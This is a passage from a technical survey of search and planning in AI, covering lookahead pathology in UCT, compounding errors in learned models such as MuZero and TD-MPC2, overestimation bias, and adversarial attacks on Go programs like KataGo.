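One possible remedy is to choose the search depth separately for each situation, and *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) reports promising first results. On a fixed map, a designer can work out good depths in advance for pairs of starting points and goals.

### When more simulations lead to worse moves

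For decades, research on lookahead pathology in two-player games focused on minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT has the same problem. They designed a family of artificial games, called *critical win-loss games*, in which every position is a win for one side.

If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another lost position. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability κ, the *critical rate*. Every move therefore keeps the win at κ = 0, and only one does at κ = 1. The rate is the same for both players. A program can generate positions as the search reaches them, so the games can be very large.

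UCT also needs a value for each new leaf. Nguyen and Ramanujan collected Stockfish's evaluations of about 100,000 chess positions reached by random moves and another 100,000 reached by strong play. They used 20-ply searches to separate the won positions from the lost ones. They then gave each won or lost leaf in the artificial game a random score from the matching group. The two groups' scores overlap, so they are informative but often misleading.

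The main experiment used games 50 plies deep, with κ at 0.9 or 1, three branching factors, both collections of scores and five values of the exploration constant c, which sets how strongly UCT favours moves it has rarely tried. For each of the 60 combinations, the researchers generated 500 games and ran UCT with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. They divided its accuracy at each number of iterations by its accuracy at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 means that the extra search made UCT less accurate.

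At κ = 1, UCT showed the pathology in all 30 settings. It could choose good moves with a tree of 100 positions but worse ones after the tree grew to 10,000. At κ = 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and strong exploration. In further tests at κ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. The result at κ = 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep and with evaluations from the board game Othello.

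### Averages over perfect values

UCT can also go wrong even when every leaf value is correct, because it backs up averages. In one example, κ = 1, each position has two moves, and White has one winning move and one losing move. The table shows, for each move, the share of positions below it that White can win.

| Plies after White's move | Winning move | Losing move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
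| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 65.625% | 3.125% |

After the winning move, many later positions are still losses, because White has had chances to go wrong. After the losing move, many are wins because Black has. With b moves per position, each ply multiplies the gap by

1 − κ(1 − 1/b)

At κ = 1 this factor is 1/b, so the gap shrinks faster in games with more moves per position. With b = 2, the factor is 0.75 at κ = 0.5, so about 6% of the gap remains after ten plies, compared with 0.1% at κ = 1.

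Most positions in a full tree lie near the bottom, where the gap is smallest. In the example, the moves' average shares of wins differ by 43 percentage points when the search has filled three layers below each move, but by only one point when it has filled ten. The order in which the search fills the unfinished bottom layer can then determine which move looks better. Minimax with the same perfect values would choose correctly at any depth.

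UCT normally avoids filling the tree so evenly, because it gives more visits to moves that do well. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the pathology occurs at κ = 1, even with perfect leaf values, if c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for a budget of N positions. For N = 1,000 this is about 8,500, compared with the usual √2, so the theorem covers only extreme exploration. In their experiments, the pathology appeared only under strong exploration when leaf values were perfect, but at every c they tried when the values were noisy chess scores. More exploration does harm here, although it is a natural remedy for the chain of decisions on which UCT fails.

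Averaging random rollouts can work very well in other games. In an older model that Nguyen and Ramanujan examined, every mistake loses the player a fixed number of points, and the final total decides the winner. The gap between the average outcomes of a good and a bad move is therefore the same at any depth, and one-ply lookahead with enough random rollouts almost always picks the right move. Like minimax, averaging works much better when a single mistake only slightly changes a position's prospects.

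Backing up maxima and minima doesn't prevent the pathology if the leaf values are noisy. Alpha-beta search showed it too, particularly at κ of 0.7 or more and with many moves per position. Its errors compound as they do in Beal's model. The chess scores were finely graded, so the pathology doesn't require a coarse evaluation. UCT showed few signs of the pathology in Pearl's game, where minimax does badly, although memory limited those tests to small games.

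### How far the result reaches

Chess partly resembles these games, since 40–50% of the positions in the chess sample described earlier had a critical rate above 0.9. But the rate in chess varied widely between positions, whereas each artificial game keeps a single rate throughout. By 36 plies into the game, most chess positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

How the leaves were scored probably matters too. Each score was an independent random draw that depended only on whether the position was won or lost. A real evaluation also reflects the size of the advantage, which prevented the pathology in Luštrek's model. The scores came from Stockfish's older hand-written formula, and the search had no policy prior to steer it away from bad moves. A good prior would reduce the share of visits to blunders, although nobody tested this in the artificial games.

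Nguyen and Ramanujan leave to future work whether UCT gets worse with more search in any real game. MuZero's play in Go improved with longer searches, which is some evidence against such a decline. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that anyone using UCT in a new domain first plot its decision quality against the number of simulations.

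## Planning through a learned model of the environment

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves, produce the position that follows each move, and detect when the game has ended. A robot, or an agent that plays a video game from the screen, has to learn a model from recorded experience instead, usually as a neural network. The search then compares futures predicted by the model, so a plan that works in the model may fail in the real environment.

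### How small errors grow

A plan of several steps feeds the model its own predictions. Suppose a robot's model predicts where a rolling ball will be, and each prediction adds an error of 1 mm. The error from earlier steps carries over too, and the environment may shrink or stretch it. If each step multiplies the existing error by L, the total after k steps can reach

1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1) millimetres.

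| Surface | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groove that guides the ball (L = 0.8) | 1 mm | 3.4 mm | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| Flat table (L = 1) | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| Bumps that deflect the ball (L = 1.5) | 1 mm | 13 mm | 113 mm | 6.6 m |

The same one-step accuracy can be good enough to plan 20 steps ahead for an object moving along a groove, which keeps prediction errors small, but useless for an object moving among bumps, which make the errors grow. In a board game, a model that predicts the next position correctly 98% of the time predicts a full line of 35 moves correctly only about half the time.

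The values in the table are also optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that each new prediction is as accurate as the first. After a few steps, the model's input is a state it predicted itself, which may be unlike anything in the training data, such as one with the ball half inside a wall.

### Less data, shorter horizon

An agent with a poor model can do better by planning less far ahead, even when computation is unlimited. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as a form of overfitting. The paper's agent estimates its model by counting how often each action led to each state. With few observations, the counts partly reflect chance, and a planner that looks far ahead can choose a policy that works only if those chance patterns hold in the real environment.

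They controlled the horizon by having the agent plan with a discount factor γ lower than the task's own, γ_eval. They then fixed the rewards and counted the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, the only such policy is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and under mild conditions it eventually includes at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A larger γ therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more ways to fit noise.

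With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's loss compared with optimal play is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and Π is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of neglecting distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the cost of the inaccurate model. It rises with γ and falls with more data, so the best γ usually lies somewhere in between and moves up as data accumulate.

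The bound is numerically very weak. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and 100,000 observations of each action in each state, it is lowest near γ = 0.965. It still allows a loss of about 85 there, although no policy can have a value above 100.

In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each. On average, the best planning discount was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. By the usual conversion, 1/(1 − γ), that is a horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 for the task. No single discount was best for every amount of data, but the agent could choose a good one by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and testing the plan on the rest.

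The same pattern appeared in UCT, although there the simulator was accurate and the errors came from sampling. On a task where a rover collects rock samples, an intermediate search depth always gave the most reward. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

A horizon of two or three steps is unlikely to work well in general. In the random problems, every state offers some reward and each action leads at random to one of up to five states, so planning far ahead gains little. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, an agent with a two-step horizon would wander until it was near the exit, unless it used value estimates at the leaves to choose its direction.

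Another way to limit compounding error is to keep the model's rollouts short and use them only for training. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, which started short rollouts from states the agent had visited in the real environment and trained a policy on the results. The agent then followed that policy without search.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero does search with its model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

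- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a block of numbers called a hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value.

The representation function runs once, at the root. Each simulation then uses the PUCT rule to choose a path down the tree, calls the other two functions once and adds one hidden state. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, but these never occur in the training games, so the policy soon learns to give them almost no probability. The search can also continue past checkmate, and the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

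Training uses sequences from recorded games. The representation function encodes one moment of the game, and the dynamics function then runs forward five steps with the actions that the agent really took. At the start and after each step, the training procedure compares the predictions with three targets:

1. The predicted reward should match the reward that the agent received.
2. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari, the target is the next ten rewards plus the discounted value that the search estimated at that point.
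3. The predicted policy should match the share of visits that the search gave to each action at that moment.

The procedure adds up the errors and adjusts all three functions together. The later predictions start from hidden states the model itself produced, so training directly penalizes errors that compound within five steps.

Schrittwieser and colleagues left future images out of the targets because a model that has to redraw the screen uses most of its capacity on details that may not matter, and because planning with full images requires too much computation. For Atari, the representation function takes in about 1.2 million numbers and returns 9,216. A flickering background can disappear from the hidden state if it affects neither the score nor the choice of action. The aim is *value equivalence*: a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment,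 even if the hidden states correspond to nothing real. But the model has much less to learn from at each step when the targets are a few rewards and values than when they include a whole image.

Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it scored 0, while human testers averaged 4,753.

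### Searching beyond five steps

Training covers five steps, but the search can go further. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports search depths for its own version of MuZero, which largely follows the original's training settings. With 50 simulations per move, the search trees averaged 14.5 steps deep across 26 Atari games. The deepest trees came close to 50 steps, which happens when nearly every simulation extends the same line.

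How well the model works at such depths depends on the game. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even with ten seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, MuZero's scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model is less accurate.

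Later work supports that explanation. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps but were blurred after 20. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, moving objects blurred or vanished sooner, and the predictions drifted from the real game beyond the five steps used in training.

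A blurred picture is only weak evidence of a bad model. The decoder failed to draw Breakout's ball even from the current screen, with no prediction involved, yet the Breakout agent averaged 359 points, compared with about 30 for human testers. Guei and colleagues conclude that search makes up for many of the model's errors but that very large search trees can still weaken play.

### Actions the policy rarely takes

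MuZero learns its model from games it played itself, so the model has little data on actions its policy avoids. But a search has to evaluate some of those actions to improve on the policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate the model is on such actions in Breakout and two small control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander.

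He and colleagues started from states that trained agents had reached and compared the model's predicted total reward for a sequence of actions with the actual total from the environment. For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over a few steps, but the errors grew steadily up to the length of the training sequences (five steps in Breakout and ten in the other two tasks). They then evaluated every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole). The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

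To see what this does to planning, they replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with random rollouts inside the model. In Cart Pole this search worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, search improved modestly on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

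MuZero's prior therefore saves simulations and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate, but it also makes large improvements hard to find. The complete failures probably overstate the problem, because the random rollouts could run for 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, far longer than the training sequences. MuZero's normal search stops at a leaf and uses the value network. The study also covers only three environments, and none is a board game, where the model seems to work best.

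### Planning with continuous actions

A robot's motor can apply any force within a range, so an agent controlling it cannot build a search tree by listing every possible action. In *model predictive control*, the agent instead compares whole sequences of actions over a short horizon to find a good one. It executes the first action in that sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

TD-MPC2, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a learned model. Like MuZero it plans in hidden states, but its training also pushes each predicted hidden state toward the one that the network computes from the real next observation. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it the state of the art among methods of this kind and describe how it plans:

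1. **Sample.** The agent draws candidate action sequences, some at random and some from a learned policy.
2. **Score.** It runs each sequence through the model and adds up the discounted rewards and the value of the final state.
3. **Resample.** It draws new candidates based on the best sequences and scores them, then repeats this several times.
4. **Act.** It picks one of the final sequences, favouring high scores, and executes only the first action. Then it observes the result and starts again.

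The agent scores only the sampled paths, using the same formula as in fixed-depth search. After N steps, it discounts the final value by γ^N. The final value is the learned value of following the policy from the last predicted state.

The table shows one round with made-up numbers, for a motor with forces between −1 and 1, three steps and γ = 0.9.

| Forces | Predicted rewards | Final value | Score |
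|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 4.65 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 6.08 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 6.89 |
| −0.7, 0.1, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2.92 |

The second and third sequences are the best. In a simplified version that weights them equally, their average is 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, and each force lies 0.1 from its average. In the next round, the agent would draw most of its candidates within about 0.1 or 0.2 of those averages. If the sequence it finally chooses starts with a force of 0.55, the agent applies that force and discards the other two.

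Replanning after every action limits the damage from compounding error, because each plan starts from a real observation. An error in the third predicted step can still lead to a poor first action, but the agent observes the actual state and replans before it takes a third action. Luštrek and Bulitko's path-finding agent lacked this protection because it walked to the edge of its search before planning again.

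### Why three steps is usual

Planners of this kind often look only three steps ahead. According to Chang and colleagues, a short horizon limits how much model errors compound and keeps the number of possible sequences manageable. If one action in five is good at each step, a random three-step sequence has a 1 in 125 chance of being good at every step, and a ten-step sequence has a chance of about 1 in 10 million. Drawing candidates from the learned policy improves these odds, but only to the extent that the policy is already good. A better model does not reduce the number of possible sequences, and Chang and colleagues found that search can fail even when the model is accurate.

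With so short a horizon, most of the estimated return comes from the final value. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the total discounted return is 100. The three predicted rewards contribute 2.97 of that, and the value estimate must account for the other 97.03.

### Planning over several actions at once

A search can also reach further if one branch covers a sequence of several actions, called an *option*. With 18 actions there are 5,832 sequences of three and about 34 million of six, so OptionZero, the extension of MuZero by Huang and colleagues, considers only one option in each state. It is the longest sequence, up to a set limit, that the policy would follow with a probability above 0.5. If the policy's most probable action has a probability of 0.8 at every step, three such actions in a row have a probability of 0.51 and four have 0.41, so the option has three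 actions.

An extra output of the network predicts this sequence of actions, called an option, directly from the current state. The dynamics function learns to predict the state at the end of the option and the total discounted reward in a single step, so an option takes no more simulations than a single action. During the search, PUCT first selects an action as usual. If the option begins with that action, a second comparison decides whether to take the single action or the whole option.

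Huang and colleagues tested limits of three and six actions on 26 Atari games, with 50 simulations per move. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%.

| Longest option | Mean score | Median score | Games better than MuZero | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MuZero) | 923% | 328% | – | 14.5 |
| 3 | 1,054% | 392% | 20 | 20.7 |
| 6 | 1,026% | 330% | 17 | 24.9 |

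The paper's headline improvement of 131.58% is the difference in percentage points between the first two means, a relative gain of about 14%. Most of the difference comes from two games, James Bond (about 59 points) and Up'n Down (about 27). The median and the number of improved games suggest that the benefit extends beyond these two, at least for options of up to three actions.

Greater depth did not reliably bring higher scores. The six-action version searched deepest but did worse overall than the three-action version. In Hero, the average tree depth fell from 22 steps to 12, while the score rose from about 13,600 to 19,900. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 1,098 to 907. Huang and colleagues think the dynamics function performed poorly there because the game requires many different combinations of actions. Replacing several small predictions with one jump leaves fewer chances for errors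 to compound, but each jump is harder to learn.

About three quarters of the options that the agents executed repeated one action, such as moving up in Freeway. Executing a whole option also means acting for several steps without replanning. When Huang and colleagues let the three-action version plan with options but execute one action at a time, its mean score was 1,008%, preserving about two thirds of the gain. This version did better in Gopher, which requires precise timing, but lost the whole improvement over MuZero in Seaquest.

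## How search exploits errors in the value estimate

A planner with a perfect model can still choose badly because the value estimates at its leaves contain errors. A search compares many leaves and acts on the highest estimate, so it tends to pick a leaf whose estimate is too high. Thrun and Schwartz described this *overestimation bias* in 1993 for agents that learn by taking a maximum over approximate values.

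### The highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose that every leaf is worth exactly 0 and that the network's estimate of each one has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of four estimates averages 1.03, and the highest of 16 averages 1.77. A search that backs up the maximum of 16 leaves therefore overestimates the value by 1.77 on average.

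For n leaves, the highest estimate averages roughly √(2 ln n) − 0.5. A full tree with A actions and depth d has A^d leaves, so the bias grows roughly as √(d ln A). Discounting works against this growth because it multiplies the leaf values by γ^d at the root. The table shows both effects for four actions.

| Depth | Leaves | Average of the highest estimate | Bias at the root, γ = 0.9 | Bias at the root, γ = 0.99 |
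|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 million | 4.87 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 7.13 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

Real networks tend to make similar errors on similar states, so the bias in a real tree is usually smaller than this.

The bias does harm when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an agent's usual action leads to a familiar state, which its network correctly values at 1. The other leaves are unfamiliar, worth 0, and estimated with the same unit noise as before. With three unfamiliar leaves, at least one looks better than the familiar state 40% of the time. With 15, this happens 93% of the time, so the larger search makes the worse choice more often.

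Trained agents often spend most of their training on the actions they favour, so their estimates are less reliable for the states that other actions lead to. Using an estimate on states unlike those in its training data is called *distribution shift*, and a search that tries every action causes a lot of it.

### Atari agents with a perfect simulator

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, observed the problem in agents that already played Atari games very well. They added an exhaustive search to publicly available agents trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. An exact emulator supplied every future screen and reward, and the agent's own value network scored the leaves. In many games the agents' scores fell, sometimes to the level of random play. They fell most when the search was only one step deep.

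In one frame of Breakout, the ball is falling and the agent should move left. Its network gives that action the highest value, but with a one-step search the agent moves right. The network gives a low value to the screen that follows a move left, which is reasonable because the agent is close to losing, but it overrates the screens that follow the other actions. The agent had rarely taken those actions in such situations, so training had hardly corrected these estimates.

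To check this explanation, Hallak and colleagues measured the *Bellman error*, the gap between an action's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later. Over 200 episodes, the average error for the other actions was 1.5 times as large as for the agent's preferred action in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

The one-step search chose the agent's preferred action in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choice would match it more often, about 25% of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6% with Frostbite's 18. Agreement below chance is expected if the actions differ little in true value, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to one of the noisier leaves, and the preferred action has the least noise.

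Hallak and colleagues explain the large drop at depth 1 by the discount. The bias grows only as √(d ln A), while γ^d shrinks exponentially, so a deep search relies less on estimates and more on exact rewards. This is correct for very deep searches, but it doesn't explain a difference between depths 1 and 4. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari agents, the discounted bias keeps growing until about depth 50. A likelier reason is that a deeper search includes more of the real consequences, such as a missed ball. They leave this out of their mathematical model by assuming that the rewards inside the tree don't help find the best action.

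### A handicap for unfamiliar branches

Their remedy, Bellman-Corrected Tree Search (BCTS), lowers the score of every branch that doesn't start with the agent's preferred action. It subtracts

γ^d × [ √(ln A) × (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d−1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8 ]

where δₒ is the Bellman error of the preferred action and δₑ is the average error of the others. The search computes these errors anyway in its first step, and they stand in for the unknown noise at the leaves. The terms with √d and √(d−1) estimate the bias in the two parts of the tree. The part behind the preferred action has fewer leaves as well as less noise, so its bias is smaller.

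With four actions, two steps, γ = 0.99, δₒ = 1 and δₑ = 1.5, the handicap is about 1.12. The agent chooses another action only if its estimated value exceeds the preferred action's by more than that. If the noise follows the assumed pattern, the handicap cancels the difference in bias almost exactly.

With this correction, deeper search raised the scores in every game. Four steps of search more than doubled the scores of many agents and raised the Beam Rider score about fivefold. In Asteroids, search did just as well without the correction. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the handicap by a constant, which they chose by trying several values, so some of the gain comes from tuning.

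An agent that searches throughout its training doesn't need the handicap, because it visits the states its search favours and can correct its value estimates there. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents this way for two days each. As the search depth increased from 1 to 4, the score rose from 675 to 2,550 in Space Invaders and from 2,093 to 17,929 in Asteroids. The four-step agents reached these scores with about 1 million frames of experience, while an agent without search processed about 30 million in the same time.

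These runs also tested the update that Efroni and colleagues had recommended on theoretical grounds, in which the agent learns from the value its search computed. This update helped at every depth from 2 to 4 in Space Invaders but hurt at all of them in Asteroids.

### When sampling misses the good path

A search can also fail with exact values, if it never examines a good path. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states and ten actions. One action moves the agent forward, the other nine lead to a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. The planner has a perfect model and the exact value function. It draws 1,000 random sequences of n actions, and the probability that at least one of them is correct throughout is

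1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)^1000

This is 63% for three steps and about one in 10 million for ten. But an agent in this chain doesn't need to sample long sequences, because one step of lookahead is enough when the values are exact.

### The same planner in two agents

Chang and colleagues then studied learned values, using two agents with similar networks. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead by sampling action sequences. MR.Q also trains a model, but only to give its networks useful features, and it acts by following its policy network without search. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

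On 17 simulated control tasks, the planner improved TD-MPC2 on 12 and harmed MR.Q on 16. Yet MR.Q's model predicted next states more accurately on 13 of the 17, so model quality can't explain the difference.

Chang and colleagues attribute it to how the value function learns. Each training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the action that the policy network would take next, but the planner chooses the agent's actual actions. If the value function overrates an action that the policy network favours, the agent may never take that action and discover the mistake. Computing the targets with the planner would remove this mismatch but would require 256 separate searches per training batch.

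The researchers compared the value estimates at the end of training with the returns the agents earned. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every environment. The planner improved the score only in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the overestimation was smallest. This is only a correlation, so they also tried reducing the overestimation directly.

### The lowest of ten estimates

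The modified agent, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and at the end of each planned sequence. MR.Q already used the lower of two estimates in its targets.

Using the minimum penalizes actions for which the ten networks' estimates vary widely. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, while an unfamiliar action is worth 4 and its estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the lowest of ten estimates averages 4.85 for the familiar action and 2.46 for the unfamiliar one. A single network would rate the unfamiliar action higher about 16% of the time. The minimum for that action would exceed 4.85 only if all ten networks overestimated its value by more than 0.85, which has a probability of about one in 10 million. Real networks learn from the same data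 and share some errors, so the minimum gives less protection than this.

The table shows average scores on four sets of tasks. A Gym score of 1 matches the performance of TD3, an older algorithm without search. HumanoidBench uses a simulated humanoid robot.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
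| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Adding the planner to MR.Q cut its Gym score by more than half but improved its score on the humanoid with hands, even without the correction. MRS.Q scored much higher on both humanoid benchmarks than MR.Q did with or without the planner. On Gym, MRS.Q made up the loss and scored higher than MR.Q without the planner, but that difference is within the margin of error.

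MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, so the most direct evidence comes from a version of MRS.Q with two value functions and everything else unchanged. This version scored 0.63 lower than MRS.Q on Gym and 0.40 lower on the humanoid with hands. On DeepMind Control it scored only 0.04 lower, so the other changes produced most of the recovery there. MRS.Q also remained slightly behind MR.Q on that benchmark. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation matters less in these tasks because rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early.

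Other researchers have addressed the mismatch by training the policy to imitate the planner. Chang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the planner's choices changed much faster during training than the policy's did. *GEM-MPC* (2026) raises the related difficulty that recorded plans can become outdated, because they depend on the model and value function the agent had at the time. Recorded transitions don't have this problem, since they remain valid examples of how the environment works.

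Value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a test in which TD-MPC2 underestimated its returns, with much larger errors when it had trained without its planner. The planner seems to have improved the estimates by trying a wider range of actions. A planner can therefore make value estimates better or worse, depending on the rest of the training method.

### An opponent that looks for the errors

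In a two-player game, an opponent can steer a program toward positions that the program overrates. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and uses Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero does.

The attacking program, or *adversary*, also learned in the style of AlphaZero, but it played all its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

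The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, the value network usually puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often drops only one move before the capture, when the ring is already lost.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
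| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two largest settings, so the difference between those two may be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way.

More search improves play only slowly because the errors are not independent. The same network scores every leaf, and it overrates nearly every position in which the ring is still on the board, so comparing more of these positions does not reveal the error. The search has to go deep enough to reach the capture itself, or at least a position that the network evaluates correctly.

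One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

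*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was training on more such positions, as later KataGo networks had done. The second was nine rounds in which a KataGo network learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat it. The third was a Go program trained with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods. New adversaries beat all three. The table gives the adversaries' win rates by the defender's visits per move, and the 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

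| Defender | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | – | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the last round | – | – | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

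In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This attack also weakened as KataGo searched more. A larger search stops some attacks almost completely, but others still win about half the time or more at 65,536 visits.

Each round of training taught the defender to beat the adversaries it had met, but not new variations on the ring, which humans can easily learn to defend against. The defences increased the computation needed to find an attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

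The vision transformer also lost games, so convolutional networks alone don't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. When a program plays only against itself, its opponent has the same weakness, so neither side attacks the ring and the value network gets little evidence that the ring is in danger.

Architecture may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, this reduced the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But these games came from an existing adversary. Several of the other defences also did well against old attacks and failed once an adversary could train against them.

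Small games with known solutions show that such errors exist even when nobody is looking for them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with perfect play in Connect Four and in Chomp, where players take turns eating a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. The agents became strong through self-play but did not reliably choose optimal moves. Additional training signals brought them much closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp, which suggests that the usual self-play and search had left errors the agents could have learned to avoid.

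## Lookahead when information is hidden

A chess or Go program with an exact value for every position would play perfectly by looking one step ahead. But in poker, where players hide their cards, a program can search with the correct equilibrium value for every leaf and still choose badly.

Suppose all the shared cards in a poker hand have been dealt, the pot is $100, and the opponent bets another $100. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one. The player facing the bet has a medium hand, which beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. Folding is worth $0. Calling wins $200 against a weak hand and loses $100 against a strong one.

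- If the opponent bets with every strong hand and a third of the weak ones, three bets in four come from strong hands, and calling loses $25 on average.
- If the opponent bets with every hand, half the bets come from strong hands, and calling wins $50 on average.

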